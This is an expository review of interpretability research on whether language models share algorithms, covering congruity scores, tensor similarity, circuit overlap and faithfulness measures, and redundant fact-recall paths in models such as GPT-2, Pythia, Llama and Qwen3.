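With three numbers instead of ten, one of the sorting methods puts the list in descending order, adds 0, 1 and 2 to successive elements, and checks whether the results are all equal. The list 3, 1, 2 becomes 3, 2, 1 and then 3, 3, 3, so it passes. The list 1, 2, 2 becomes 2, 2, 1 and then 2, 3, 3, so it fails. One of the counting methods replaces each element with the number of smaller elements in the list, then checks for repeats. The list 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 0, 1, which has no repeats, so it passes. The list 1, 2, 2 becomes 0, 1, 1, which repeats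 1, so it fails.

The researchers compiled each of six algorithms into a transformer and made 100 variants of it, with 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads per layer and vectors of 32 to 2,048 entries. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy would hardly distinguish them. Variants of the same algorithm had high congruity scores. Different sorting methods averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting methods. Congruity therefore separated the two broad approaches almost completely and was intermediate for different algorithms that share their first step.

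This is good evidence that the score can detect differences between algorithms in networks with different designs. But Sun and Toneva made the variants by training new, randomly initialised networks to respond to interventions in the same way as the compiled original, which requires knowing the algorithm in advance. With an ordinary language model, researchers would have to make variants by altering unused parts instead. The experiment therefore tests the comparison of vectors but not that way of making variants.

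### Name tracking in GPT-2 and Pythia

The next test ran pretrained models with 85 million to 2.9 billion weights on the name-tracking task. Earlier circuit studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models share another. For example, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reported that certain heads help Pythia by lowering the score of the wrong name, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 hurt performance by lowering the score of the right one.

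Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known circuit with those from a prompt in which the two names had swapped places. They then compared the models' vectors on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. It was higher between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, and between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva couldn't explain these exceptions, but they suggest that the heads that copy the right name, which both families have, may represent it in similar ways.

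The averages match the earlier findings, but they don't show that the score depends on the algorithm. Each family has its own training data and design, which could make its models' vectors similar on any task. With only two families, a test that only detected whether a model was a Pythia model would give the same pattern. A better control would be a task that both families solve by the same algorithm, where congruity between families should be high.

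It's also debatable whether the families use different algorithms here. Some heads in both families copy the right name, so a coarse description would fit all the models, but one that included the score-lowering heads would distinguish the families.

Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token in ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens and about the same for articles and prepositions. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend more on grammar. A middling score like 0.48 is hard to interpret, because it is slightly higher than the average between different sorting algorithms but doesn't imply that the two language tasks are as closely related as two ways of sorting a list.

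### What the two bounds guarantee

Sun and Toneva also try to prove that similar vectors go with equivalent interpretations. Their two bounds are

$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + 2\omega + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$$

$$d_{\text{interp}} \ge \frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\lambda + 1}$$

Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two models' hidden vectors, and $\Delta$ bounds how much their outputs differ. Each $\delta$ bounds how far a model's hidden vectors are from being a linear recoding of its outputs. The term $\omega$ accounts for what the vectors miss about the circuit, and $\lambda$ measures how much a small change in the circuit can change the vectors.

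The upper bound guarantees that two interpretations are close if the models' vectors are similar, the error terms are small, and neither interpretation ignores much variation between networks. If either interpretation ignores a lot of variation, the two can be far apart under the bound no matter how similar the vectors are. This matters in practice because large models have many components that a given task doesn't use, and these can vary without affecting the interpretation.

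The lower bound, meant for the opposite case in which the vectors differ too much for the interpretations to be equivalent, is uninformative. A lemma in the paper's appendix proves that, under the same assumptions, $d_{\text{repr}}$ is never larger than $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$. The fraction's numerator is therefore never positive, so the bound only repeats that a distance can't be negative.

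The cause is the assumption that hidden vectors are nearly linear recodings of the outputs. If they are, two models with similar outputs must have similar vectors. This is a poor assumption for fact recall. For example, the country model answers "German" for people from both Germany and Austria, so its answer doesn't determine which country its hidden vectors encode. Its $\delta$ would have to be large, which would make the upper bound loose too. The support for Congruity therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

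### What a test on fact recall would need

Sun and Toneva didn't apply Congruity to fact recall. Anyone who did would first need a set of facts that both models recall exactly.

The next step would be to find the components that don't matter. Sun and Toneva point out that this is easier than finding a minimal circuit, since patching can quickly find individually unimportant components. But when two heads back each other up, each looks unimportant on its own, so the experimenter would have to check that every variant still recalled the facts. The variants would also need changes to MLP modules, whereas the name-tracking experiment altered only attention heads.

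The choice of people matters because the score depends on linear maps. A linear map can turn countries into their main languages, so the country model's vectors could predict the direct model's vectors quite well. Predicting in the other direction is harder, because a Spanish speaker could be from Spain, Mexico or Argentina. Congruity uses the worse of the two directions, so it could detect the difference between the models if the prompts included people from several countries that share a language, as well as exceptions like Kissinger.

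However, if both models represent both properties but each uses a different one, their vectors could be very similar even though their algorithms differ. Congruity could still distinguish the models if each one's variants changed the property it doesn't use, since the country would then vary among the direct model's variants but stay fixed among the country model's. Making such variants would require altering individual directions in the vectors, because a single head might carry both properties.

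The experiment would also need controls. Comparing Pythia models that differ only in their random seed could show how high the score gets when models share a design and training data. Comparing small networks trained to follow the direct algorithm with ones trained to follow the country algorithm could show whether the score drops when the algorithms differ.

*Model Alignment Search* (2025) tests more directly what models use, also without needing a full description of the algorithm. It learns a rotation for each model, swaps part of the rotated vector from one model into another, and checks whether the second model then behaves as expected. Using it to test recall would be much like translating the change from Germany to France between models, and would also need prompts about people like Kissinger.

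### Comparing networks by their weights

Congruity depends on the prompts, and two networks could behave alike on all of them but differ elsewhere. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid this problem with tensor similarity, a score that they calculate from the weights alone. It works only for tensor-based models, whose calculations consist entirely of additions and multiplications. A basic layer in such a model computes

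$$y = D\left(Lx \odot Rx\right)$$

where $L$, $R$ and $D$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The output is a polynomial in the inputs, and stacking layers gives a polynomial of higher degree. All the weights can therefore, in principle, be combined into one large table of coefficients, called a tensor.

Different weights can produce the same polynomial. If $L$ picks out $x_1$ and $R$ picks out $x_2$, the layer computes $x_1x_2$. Exchanging $L$ and $R$ gives $x_2x_1$, which is the same function, although comparing the old $L$ with the new one would show no similarity at all. Tensor similarity removes such differences and then takes the cosine between the two tables:

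$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\langle A, B\rangle}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

The inner product is weighted so that the score measures how well the two models' outputs agree, on average, over normally distributed random inputs. The score equals 1 exactly when one model's output is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether the score could detect hidden behaviour in a small model that reads digits from photographs. They trained it to answer "9" whenever a picture contained a small black diamond. It did so 96% of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary test pictures remained at 81%. They then measured how much more similar versions of the model were within each period, before or after this training, than between the two periods. The gap was 0.09 for outputs on ordinary pictures, 0.15 for raw weights and 0.24 for tensor similarity. The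 tensor similarity gap rose to 0.43 when they looked only at the part of the tensor that produces the answer "9". Outputs on pictures with the diamond gave a larger gap of 0.62, but that comparison requires knowing about the diamond.

Tensor similarity was also used to compare 101 versions of a two-layer language model, saved during a single training run. The model had about 2.9 million weights and no MLP modules. Tensor similarity showed sharp transitions between stages of training that other measures did not clearly separate. We can't tell from this test how well it would compare two separately trained language models.

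Despite the paper's title, a score of 1 shows that two models compute the same function, not that they use the same algorithm. This is a much stronger condition than agreement on a list of prompts, because it covers every possible input vector. But two tensor-based models that computed the same polynomial by different steps would still score 1. A lower score would not show that the algorithms differed either, since tensor-based versions of the direct model and its Polish-trained copy would score below 1 despite following the same steps.

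Researchers can't yet apply the method to the models in the fact-recall studies, because GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen all use operations that aren't polynomials, such as the softmax in their attention heads. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that tensor-based language models can perform about as well as standard ones, so researchers could train two of these models on the same facts and compare how they recall those facts.

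## How "shared circuit" is measured

When researchers say that two tasks share a circuit, they have usually found a circuit for each task in one model and counted the parts that both contain. This count can be misleading even within one model, and it isn't defined for circuits in different models.

### Node overlap and edge overlap

A circuit consists of nodes, normally attention heads and MLP modules, and the edges that connect them. An edge links two nodes when the later one takes as input what the earlier one added to the residual stream. The overlap between two circuits, also called intersection over union or the Jaccard index, is the number of nodes or edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

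Node overlap and edge overlap can differ greatly. In the invented circuits below, M2 is the MLP in layer 2, H20 is an attention head in layer 20, and so on.

| | Mother-tongue circuit | Capital-city circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | M2, M4, M7, H20, H25 | M2, M4, M7, H20, H27 |
| Edges | M2→M4, M4→M7, M7→H20, H20→H25 | M2→M4, M2→M7, M4→H20, M7→H27, H20→H27 |

The circuits share four of six nodes, so their node overlap is 0.67. They share only one of eight edges, so their edge overlap is 0.125.

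Circuit size affects both measures. If a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside one of 100, their overlap is only 0.1. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each contain a share $p$ of the model's edges will overlap by about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.14 if each contains a quarter of the edges but 0.01 if each contains 2%.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports the node overlap between two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, name tracking and giving the colour of an object after reading a list of coloured objects. Of the 32 heads that were important for at least one task, 25 (78%) were important for both.

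They acknowledge that they have no exact way to quantify overlap, but they also tested how the shared heads work together. GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Adjusting four heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the name circuit raised this to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap, because it depends on what the heads do.

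### Running one task's circuit on another task

Overlap counts every edge equally, but some edges matter much more than others. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether the circuit for one task could also perform another. They used GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 edges. To test a circuit, they ran the model on a prompt such as "Tirana, the capital of", but on every edge outside the circuit they substituted the signal from a prompt about another capital, such as Brasilia. If the circuit contains what the task needs, the model will still prefer "Albania" to "Brazil". They called the score faithfulness:

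$$F = \frac{m_C - m_0}{m - m_0}$$

Here $m$ is the performance of the intact model, $m_0$ is its performance with every edge replaced, and $m_C$ is its performance with only the circuit intact. Suppose the intact model scores "Albania" 4 points above "Brazil", and the fully replaced model scores it 4 points below. A circuit that scores "Albania" 2 points above "Brazil" has a faithfulness of $(2+4)/(4+4) = 0.75$.

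For each of nine tasks, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, then ran it on the other tasks. Two of the tasks were recalling a capital's country and recalling a country's capital. The circuits for these two tasks had a node overlap of at least 0.6 and an edge overlap of about 0.4, whereas most pairs of tasks had edge overlaps of 0.05 to 0.15. Each circuit also performed the other's task well. Language models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", but GPT-2 had probably seen capitals and countries in both orders during training.

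A third task, naming the category a word belongs to (diamonds are gems), showed that overlap can mislead. Its circuit had a node overlap of 0.58 with the capital-to-country circuit. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. No single overlap figure could have predicted both results. Across all pairs, node overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but this came largely from pairs with very high or very low overlap, and moderate overlap predicted little about faithfulness.

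The category circuit was much larger than the others, which probably helped it in the transfer tests. Larger circuits pass these tests more easily, and a circuit containing the whole model would pass every one. A fair test therefore needs to run in both directions, with random circuits of the same size for comparison.

A follow-up, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025), found circuits for ten tasks in each of five models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Every circuit contained every MLP module, so two circuits can have substantial node overlap without sharing any attention heads. In a model with 32 MLP modules, two circuits that each add 20 heads and have none in common would overlap by 32/72, or 0.44. For the same reason, finding MLP modules in the recall circuits of two models is no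 evidence that the models recall facts in the same way.

Edges overlapped much less, with a median of 0.11. Hanna and colleagues concluded that this "MLP backbone" accounts for most of the overlap, but excluding it shrank the circuits by at least half and lowered the median overlap only to 0.10. They must have excluded more than the edges common to all circuits, because if those edges made up half of every circuit, the overlap would have been at least 0.33. Perhaps they dropped every connection to or from an MLP module. The remaining edges overlapped almost as much as before, so the backbone isn't the only reason that circuits overlap.

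The study's main question was whether models handle grammar separately from tasks such as reasoning and retrieving facts, and the answer depended on the measure. Grammar circuits overlapped with each other (median 0.15) barely more than with the circuits for other tasks (0.11). When the researchers instead grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the grammar tasks fell into one group, and the two capital tasks formed a separate pair.

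### Different circuits that do the same job

Low overlap can also wrongly suggest that two mechanisms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models. Each prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, and the model has to continue with D. Four sets of prompts each used words from a different frequency band, based on how often the words appear in the training data, and a fifth set mixed the bands. For each model and set, the researchers drew three samples of prompts and extracted a circuit from each by removing edges that barely affected the output.

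| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Share of circuit accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

In Pythia-1.4B, a circuit extracted for rare words and one extracted for common words overlap by about 0.37. Two circuits extracted for the same frequency band overlap by only 0.385, so nearly all of the apparent difference between rare and common words comes from the extraction. The low overlap is therefore little evidence that the model copies them by different mechanisms.

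The last column may understate how much the conditions have in common in the largest model, because it counts an edge as shared only if it appears in all five. When Makou and colleagues included every edge found in at least three conditions, they closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the all-conditions core and the complete circuits in the four larger models. If a model has two interchangeable routes, the extraction may keep one in four conditions and the other in the fifth. Neither route is then in the all-conditions core, but the first is included under the three-condition threshold.

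The circuits also worked on other bands. In Pythia-1.4B they averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others. But circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this imbalance to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and it mostly reversed when they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement. The 20-point gap is still large for circuits that they call functionally interchangeable.

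Some of their other evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that edges found in only one condition improve accuracy on other conditions 81 to 97% as much as on the condition where they were found. But the reported improvements equal the full accuracy gap between the core shared by all conditions and the complete circuits, and they write elsewhere that single-condition edges add almost nothing. They probably added every edge outside the core, not just the single-condition ones. If so, this result is mostly another measure of how well whole circuits transfer.

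They also swapped residual-stream vectors between prompts from different bands, and the four larger models gave the answer belonging to the swapped vector at least 94% of the time. In three of the five models, however, they chose the last layer for the swap, where the vector already contains the answer, so those results reveal little about the steps that produced it.

The choice of test method made a bigger difference than the frequency bands did. The strict method keeps only the edges selected during extraction. A looser and more common method keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Switching to the looser method raised the accuracy of the all-conditions core by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A circuit can therefore seem complete because the looser method keeps edges that aren't part of it.

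### A control with two known mechanisms

To check that their method could also detect when circuits were not interchangeable, Makou and colleagues tried it on models with two mechanisms. They trained small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. In six models, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while removing MLP modules did the reverse.

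In these models, circuits for the same rule had an edge overlap of 0.789, and circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211. Circuits of those sizes would overlap by 0.141 by chance. Circuits transferred almost perfectly between samples of prompts for the same rule. Circuits tested on a different rule averaged 58% accuracy on what was effectively a choice between two answers, and adding the parts specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

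This is the closest the study comes to fact recall, since the memorised table resembles a store of facts. It shows that the method can distinguish looking up an answer from copying it, but those two mechanisms used different types of component. The direct and country models both use an MLP module followed by an attention head, so distinguishing them could be much harder.

### Comparing importance instead of membership

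Every overlap figure depends on the cut-off used to decide which edges belong to the circuit. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids a cut-off by scoring every edge by how much its removal harms performance, then computing the rank correlation between two sets of scores.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 kinds of problem that differed in how many digits each number had. The method still needs a cut-off, but it applies to the correlation instead of the edges, and the number of distinct circuits depended on where it was set. A threshold of 0.4 put all 64 kinds in one group, 0.6 gave about five groups, and thresholds close to 1 put nearly every kind in its own group.

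The groups seem to reflect something real. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number, and swapping the numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 points. But most edges hardly matter to any one task, so a rank correlation over all edges can largely reflect the order of the unimportant ones. Hanna and colleagues criticised the measure for this reason in their 2024 study.

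### Circuits in two different models

All these comparisons were within one model, where head 4 of layer 9 is the same part in every task. GPT-2 and Pythia have separate sets of heads, so their circuits have no parts in common to count. Even when the same design is retrained from a new random seed, heads with the same number need not correspond, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers rarely check whether a circuit reappears after retraining of this kind.

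If node overlap is calculated using the best of all possible pairings of heads, it depends only on how many heads each circuit uses in each layer. For example, a layer with 12 heads allows about 479 million pairings, and if both circuits use three heads in that layer, some of the pairings will match those heads perfectly. Researchers therefore use other comparisons.

| What they compare | Two circuits match if | Main weakness |
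|---|---|---|
| Roles | Their parts do the same jobs | Researchers find only the roles they test for |
| Relative depth | The important parts are equally far through each model | Parts at the same depth can do different jobs |
| Number of parts | Both need about the same number | Circuits of equal size can work differently |
| Wiring | Their parts connect in the same pattern | The same wiring can carry different information |

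Merullo and colleagues looked in GPT-2 Medium for a name-tracking circuit that earlier researchers had described in GPT-2 Small. When a prompt names Matthew and Robert and then repeats "Robert", some attention heads detect the repetition, inhibition heads steer later heads away from that name, and mover heads copy "Matthew" to the output. Merullo and colleagues described the circuit as reproduced because they found all these roles, in the same order, in the larger model.

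One role differs between the models, however. GPT-2 Small has heads that attend to all the names and lower their scores. The corresponding head in GPT-2 Medium attends only to the repeated name and lowers its score, which helps the right answer. This head was the most important in the circuit by the patching test. Whether the two models share a circuit therefore depends on whether "lowers the score of a name" is a detailed enough description of the role.

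This also complicates Tigges and colleagues' contrast between GPT-2 and Pythia, because in this respect GPT-2 Medium is more like Pythia than like GPT-2 Small. The resemblance might explain why Sun and Toneva's congruity score was unusually high between GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M, but not why it was also high between GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M.

Tigges and colleagues compared the roles of heads across model size and training time. They extracted circuits for four tasks from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at many points during training. Each time, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Two of the tasks, name tracking and predicting a later year, have well-understood heads. For those tasks, they scored each head in the circuits using existing tests for known roles.

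The same types of head appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name-copying heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion. Individual heads sometimes lost their role later in training, but others took it over and the model kept performing the task. Larger models generally had larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues still concluded that the algorithm tends to stay the same over training and across sizes, so by "the same" they meant the same steps and types of component, even if the specific heads and their number differed.

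The results are good evidence for a shared algorithm at that level of detail, but only within one model family and on tasks that don't involve recalling facts about a subject. The tests for attention heads' roles came from earlier work on other models, so they could miss a role that only Pythia's heads have.

### Evidence for sameness and evidence for difference

Within one model, if random circuits of the same size fail, successful transfer in both directions can show that two tasks rely on the same parts, but not that they use the same steps, because one circuit may contain two mechanisms. Failed transfer can show a difference if circuits extracted repeatedly for the same task do transfer to each other, as they did in the control with two rules.

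Unless overlap is almost complete, it can't by itself show whether two circuits use the same mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits with an overlap of 0.37 were largely interchangeable, while in the control, circuits with an overlap of 0.21 used different mechanisms. These numbers are too close, and too dependent on circuit size, to support a general threshold.

Researchers can't run a GPT-2 circuit inside Pythia, so they can't test transfer between the two models. They could still compare which tasks share a circuit within each model. If the circuit that recalls capitals could also recall mother tongues in one model but not in the other, the two models would organise recall differently. This comparison wouldn't require matching heads across models.

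Relative depth, number of parts and wiring can't establish whether two models share an algorithm. The country model and its padded copy follow the same steps at different depths, and larger Pythia models seem to use the same algorithm with more parts. The direct and country models have the same wiring but different steps.

Matching roles can support a claim of sameness or difference if interventions confirm what each part does. For fact recall, this is hardest for the MLP modules. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that researchers understand the general behaviour of these modules much less well than that of the attention heads studied in their paper. To match two models' layer-15 modules by role, a researcher would have to know whether each one supplies Merkel's country or her language, and no existing test for head types can determine that.

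## When one model recalls the same fact in several ways

A model might get from "Merkel" to "German" by several mechanisms, but when we ask whether two models recall a fact by the same mechanism, we assume that each has only one. If a researcher finds one mechanism in Llama and a different one in Qwen3, the models may differ, or both models may contain both mechanisms.

### Several paths to "German"

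Hochman and colleagues looked for such routes in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, they chose 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly and asked which layers have to process the subject's tokens before the model can answer. They defined a minimal attribute-computation path as a set of layers that is enough to produce the answer but fails if any one layer is missing.

They find these paths with two operations. *Lock* takes the vector at "Merkel" after a chosen layer and copies it into every higher layer at that position, so later layers can't change it. The path ends at the earliest layer where the model still outputs "German" after locking, which is layer 9 in their illustration.

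*Isolate* tests whether the model can recall the fact without some of the layers below that point. Suppose the experimenter keeps only layers 4 and 8. Layer 4 receives Merkel's starting vector directly, and layer 8 receives layer 4's output. The skipped layers receive vectors from the Bill Gates prompt, so any attention head that reads the subject there gets information about Gates. If the model still answers "German", the answer didn't depend on Merkel's vector in the skipped layers.

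The search jumps as far ahead as it can at each step. In the illustration, jumping from the starting vector to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so the search jumps to layer 4 instead, and then to layer 8. To find an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues repeat the search but let it continue past the original end point, up to the model's last layer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
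| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average last layer of the primary path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the primary path, counting the starting vector | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Facts with a working hybrid path | 35% | 33% |

A hybrid path joins the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one. Such paths sometimes work, which suggests that layers in different parts of the network can perform interchangeable functions.

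Several paths may use the same algorithm. An alternative path might carry out the same steps in later layers, as the country model's padded copy does. Some evidence points against this. In Llama, later tokens needed to read the subject's information in at least one layer on 50% of primary paths and 81% of alternative paths. In Qwen3, the figures were 64% and 82%. But longer paths needed this more often in general, and the alternative paths were longer, so the difference doesn't establish that the two kinds of path work differently.

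Hochman and colleagues say they don't know whether the models use the alternative paths in ordinary runs. The paths may be leftovers from training that the models use only under intervention. Their depth also depends on the method. When the experimenters filled the skipped layers with the latest vector from the path instead of Gates's vectors, the average end of the alternative path moved to layer 17.7 in Llama and 20.9 in Qwen3. The primary paths call for a milder caution, because a layer the model can do without may still contribute when present.

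The parts that matter can also change with the form of the question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched four models for small sets of heads and neurons that supported one fact in one format, such as an open question or a multiple-choice question. For facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing such a set lowered accuracy by 29 to 89% in its own format, but by at most 8% in other formats. Each set serves a different format, so the sets aren't interchangeable routes. Because the search penalised sets that affected other formats, the result shows that format-specific parts exist but doesn't rule out shared ones.

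### Backups and counterweights

Researchers had earlier found a form of redundancy when they removed components from a model and it partly recovered. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer during fact recall made another attention layer increase its effect. Earlier work on name tracking in GPT-2 Small had found backup heads, which do little until researchers remove the heads that normally copy the name.

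Removing heads one at a time can miss these backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared ways of ranking 141 of GPT-2 Small's heads by importance, scoring each on how well it picked out eight known backups. A score of 1 means every backup ranks above every other head, and a random order would give 0.5. Ranking the heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model scored 0.60. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed scored 0.94.

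When other parts of a model compensate for a removed attention head, the recovery is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this across a million tokens in Pythia-1B and found that removing a head still had a small but noticeable effect.

It may also be wrong to think of a backup as a second mechanism that switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge factual statements to be true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The experimenters varied the signal from these core neurons and measured how much each downstream unit $r$ contributed to the right verdict. Within the normal range of activations, the contribution followed a straight line:

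$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in an ordinary run, 0 when the core neurons carry no information about truth, and −1 when their signal is reversed. Of 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the units with negative slopes counterweights.

A counterweight can look like a backup. Suppose the core neurons add 5 to the right answer's score, and a counterweight with $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ subtracts 2, for a total of 3. If we remove the core signal, the counterweight's contribution rises from −2 to 0, so the total falls by 3 instead of 5. A backup would also make the drop smaller, but this model has no second route to the answer. The counterweight has only stopped subtracting because the core signal is gone.

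This account may not cover every backup. The units came from a set chosen for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsehood, and the task was to judge facts rather than recall them. In GPT-2 Small's name-tracking circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

### Two circuits that share 4% of their edges

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that do the same task with different parts. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Each circuit had to work by itself, with every other edge set to zero. On name tracking in GPT-2 Small, they found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both were 100% accurate but shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%.

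Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. A contains 3.56% of the model's edges and B contains 3.97%, which implies about 32,500 edges in all. Two random sets of these sizes would share, on average,

$$\frac{1158 \times 1289}{32{,}500} \approx 46 \text{ edges}$$

which is an overlap of 1.9%. The circuits therefore share about twice as many edges as chance would give, despite the penalty. Random draws would typically vary by only six or seven edges, so the excess of 50 isn't an accident. Part of it may arise because the edges of a working circuit have to connect, whereas random edges don't. Still, 4.1% is a small overlap, and most of each circuit is absent from the other.

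The low figure also depends on the penalty. Two ordinary searches that differed only in their random starting values shared 18.5% of their edges. Nodes overlapped much more, at 64% for A and B. But each circuit used around 70% of the model's nodes, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 54%.

According to Chen and colleagues, these circuits differ from backups because both are active in normal operation, whereas a backup head does little until the main heads fail. Their experiments don't quite show this. Each circuit works when the rest of the network is switched off, but that never happens in normal operation. When Chen and colleagues instead removed A and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below random guessing, although 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges were still in place. If B were a separate route running alongside A, the model should have kept working. Either B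 needs the 96 edges it shares with A, or the other remaining edges interfere with it.

They also found a three-edge chain that reached 86.7% accuracy on its own. It runs from the input to the first MLP module, then to one attention head in a late layer, then to the output. Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, so the chain isn't necessary. But removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%. Removing only one edge at a time would therefore have made all three seem unimportant.

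Chen and colleagues offer a proof that dissimilar circuits should be common. A network contains so many possible sets of edges that, if the edges' effects are roughly additive, some very different sets must produce nearly the same output. But that output could still differ from the full model's. They assume that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's, which is much of what they need to prove, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

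### Counting every explanation of a small network

Researchers can list every circuit in a network with a few neurons, but not in GPT-2. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks to compute logical functions and counted the explanations that met interpretability researchers' criteria. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria. They tested two strategies.

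- *Where-then-what* begins by finding a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then works out what each part of it computes.
- *What-then-where* begins with a proposed algorithm, then looks for neurons that match its variables under interventions, as in causal abstraction.

Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. Where-then-what produced 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of 536 valid interpretations per circuit. What-then-where, with only two candidate algorithms, produced 159 perfect matches between an algorithm and a set of neurons, including matches for both algorithms.

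As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 with what-then-where. Training a network to compute up to four functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. A follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

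These numbers probably overstate the problem for fact recall. Many of the circuits may differ only by a neuron that has no effect, and an explanation of a function with two binary inputs has to get only four cases right. Researchers can test a language model on people like Kissinger to rule out explanations that fit everyone else. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but they reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why.

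Some of the ambiguity comes from asking for the smallest circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Each node alone forms a circuit that reproduces the output perfectly, and the two circuits are equally small, so accuracy and size don't distinguish them. Intervening on A and B separately in the full network shows that the output depends on "A or B", so the network has one correct description, which includes both routes.

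### Comparing models that each have several mechanisms

That example suggests comparing all the mechanisms in one model with all those in the other. The two models would need to share most of their mechanisms and combine them in the same way. Sharing one wouldn't be enough, because two models that each have many mechanisms could easily share one by coincidence.

By this standard, Llama and Qwen3 look broadly alike. Both have alternative paths for about four in five facts and hybrid paths for about a third. But the relations that need the longest paths in one model aren't consistently those that need the longest in the other. The sets of paths are also incomplete, because the search returns one primary path and at most one alternative for each fact, then tries to combine them, so it can't show whether one model has three paths to "German" and the other has thirty.

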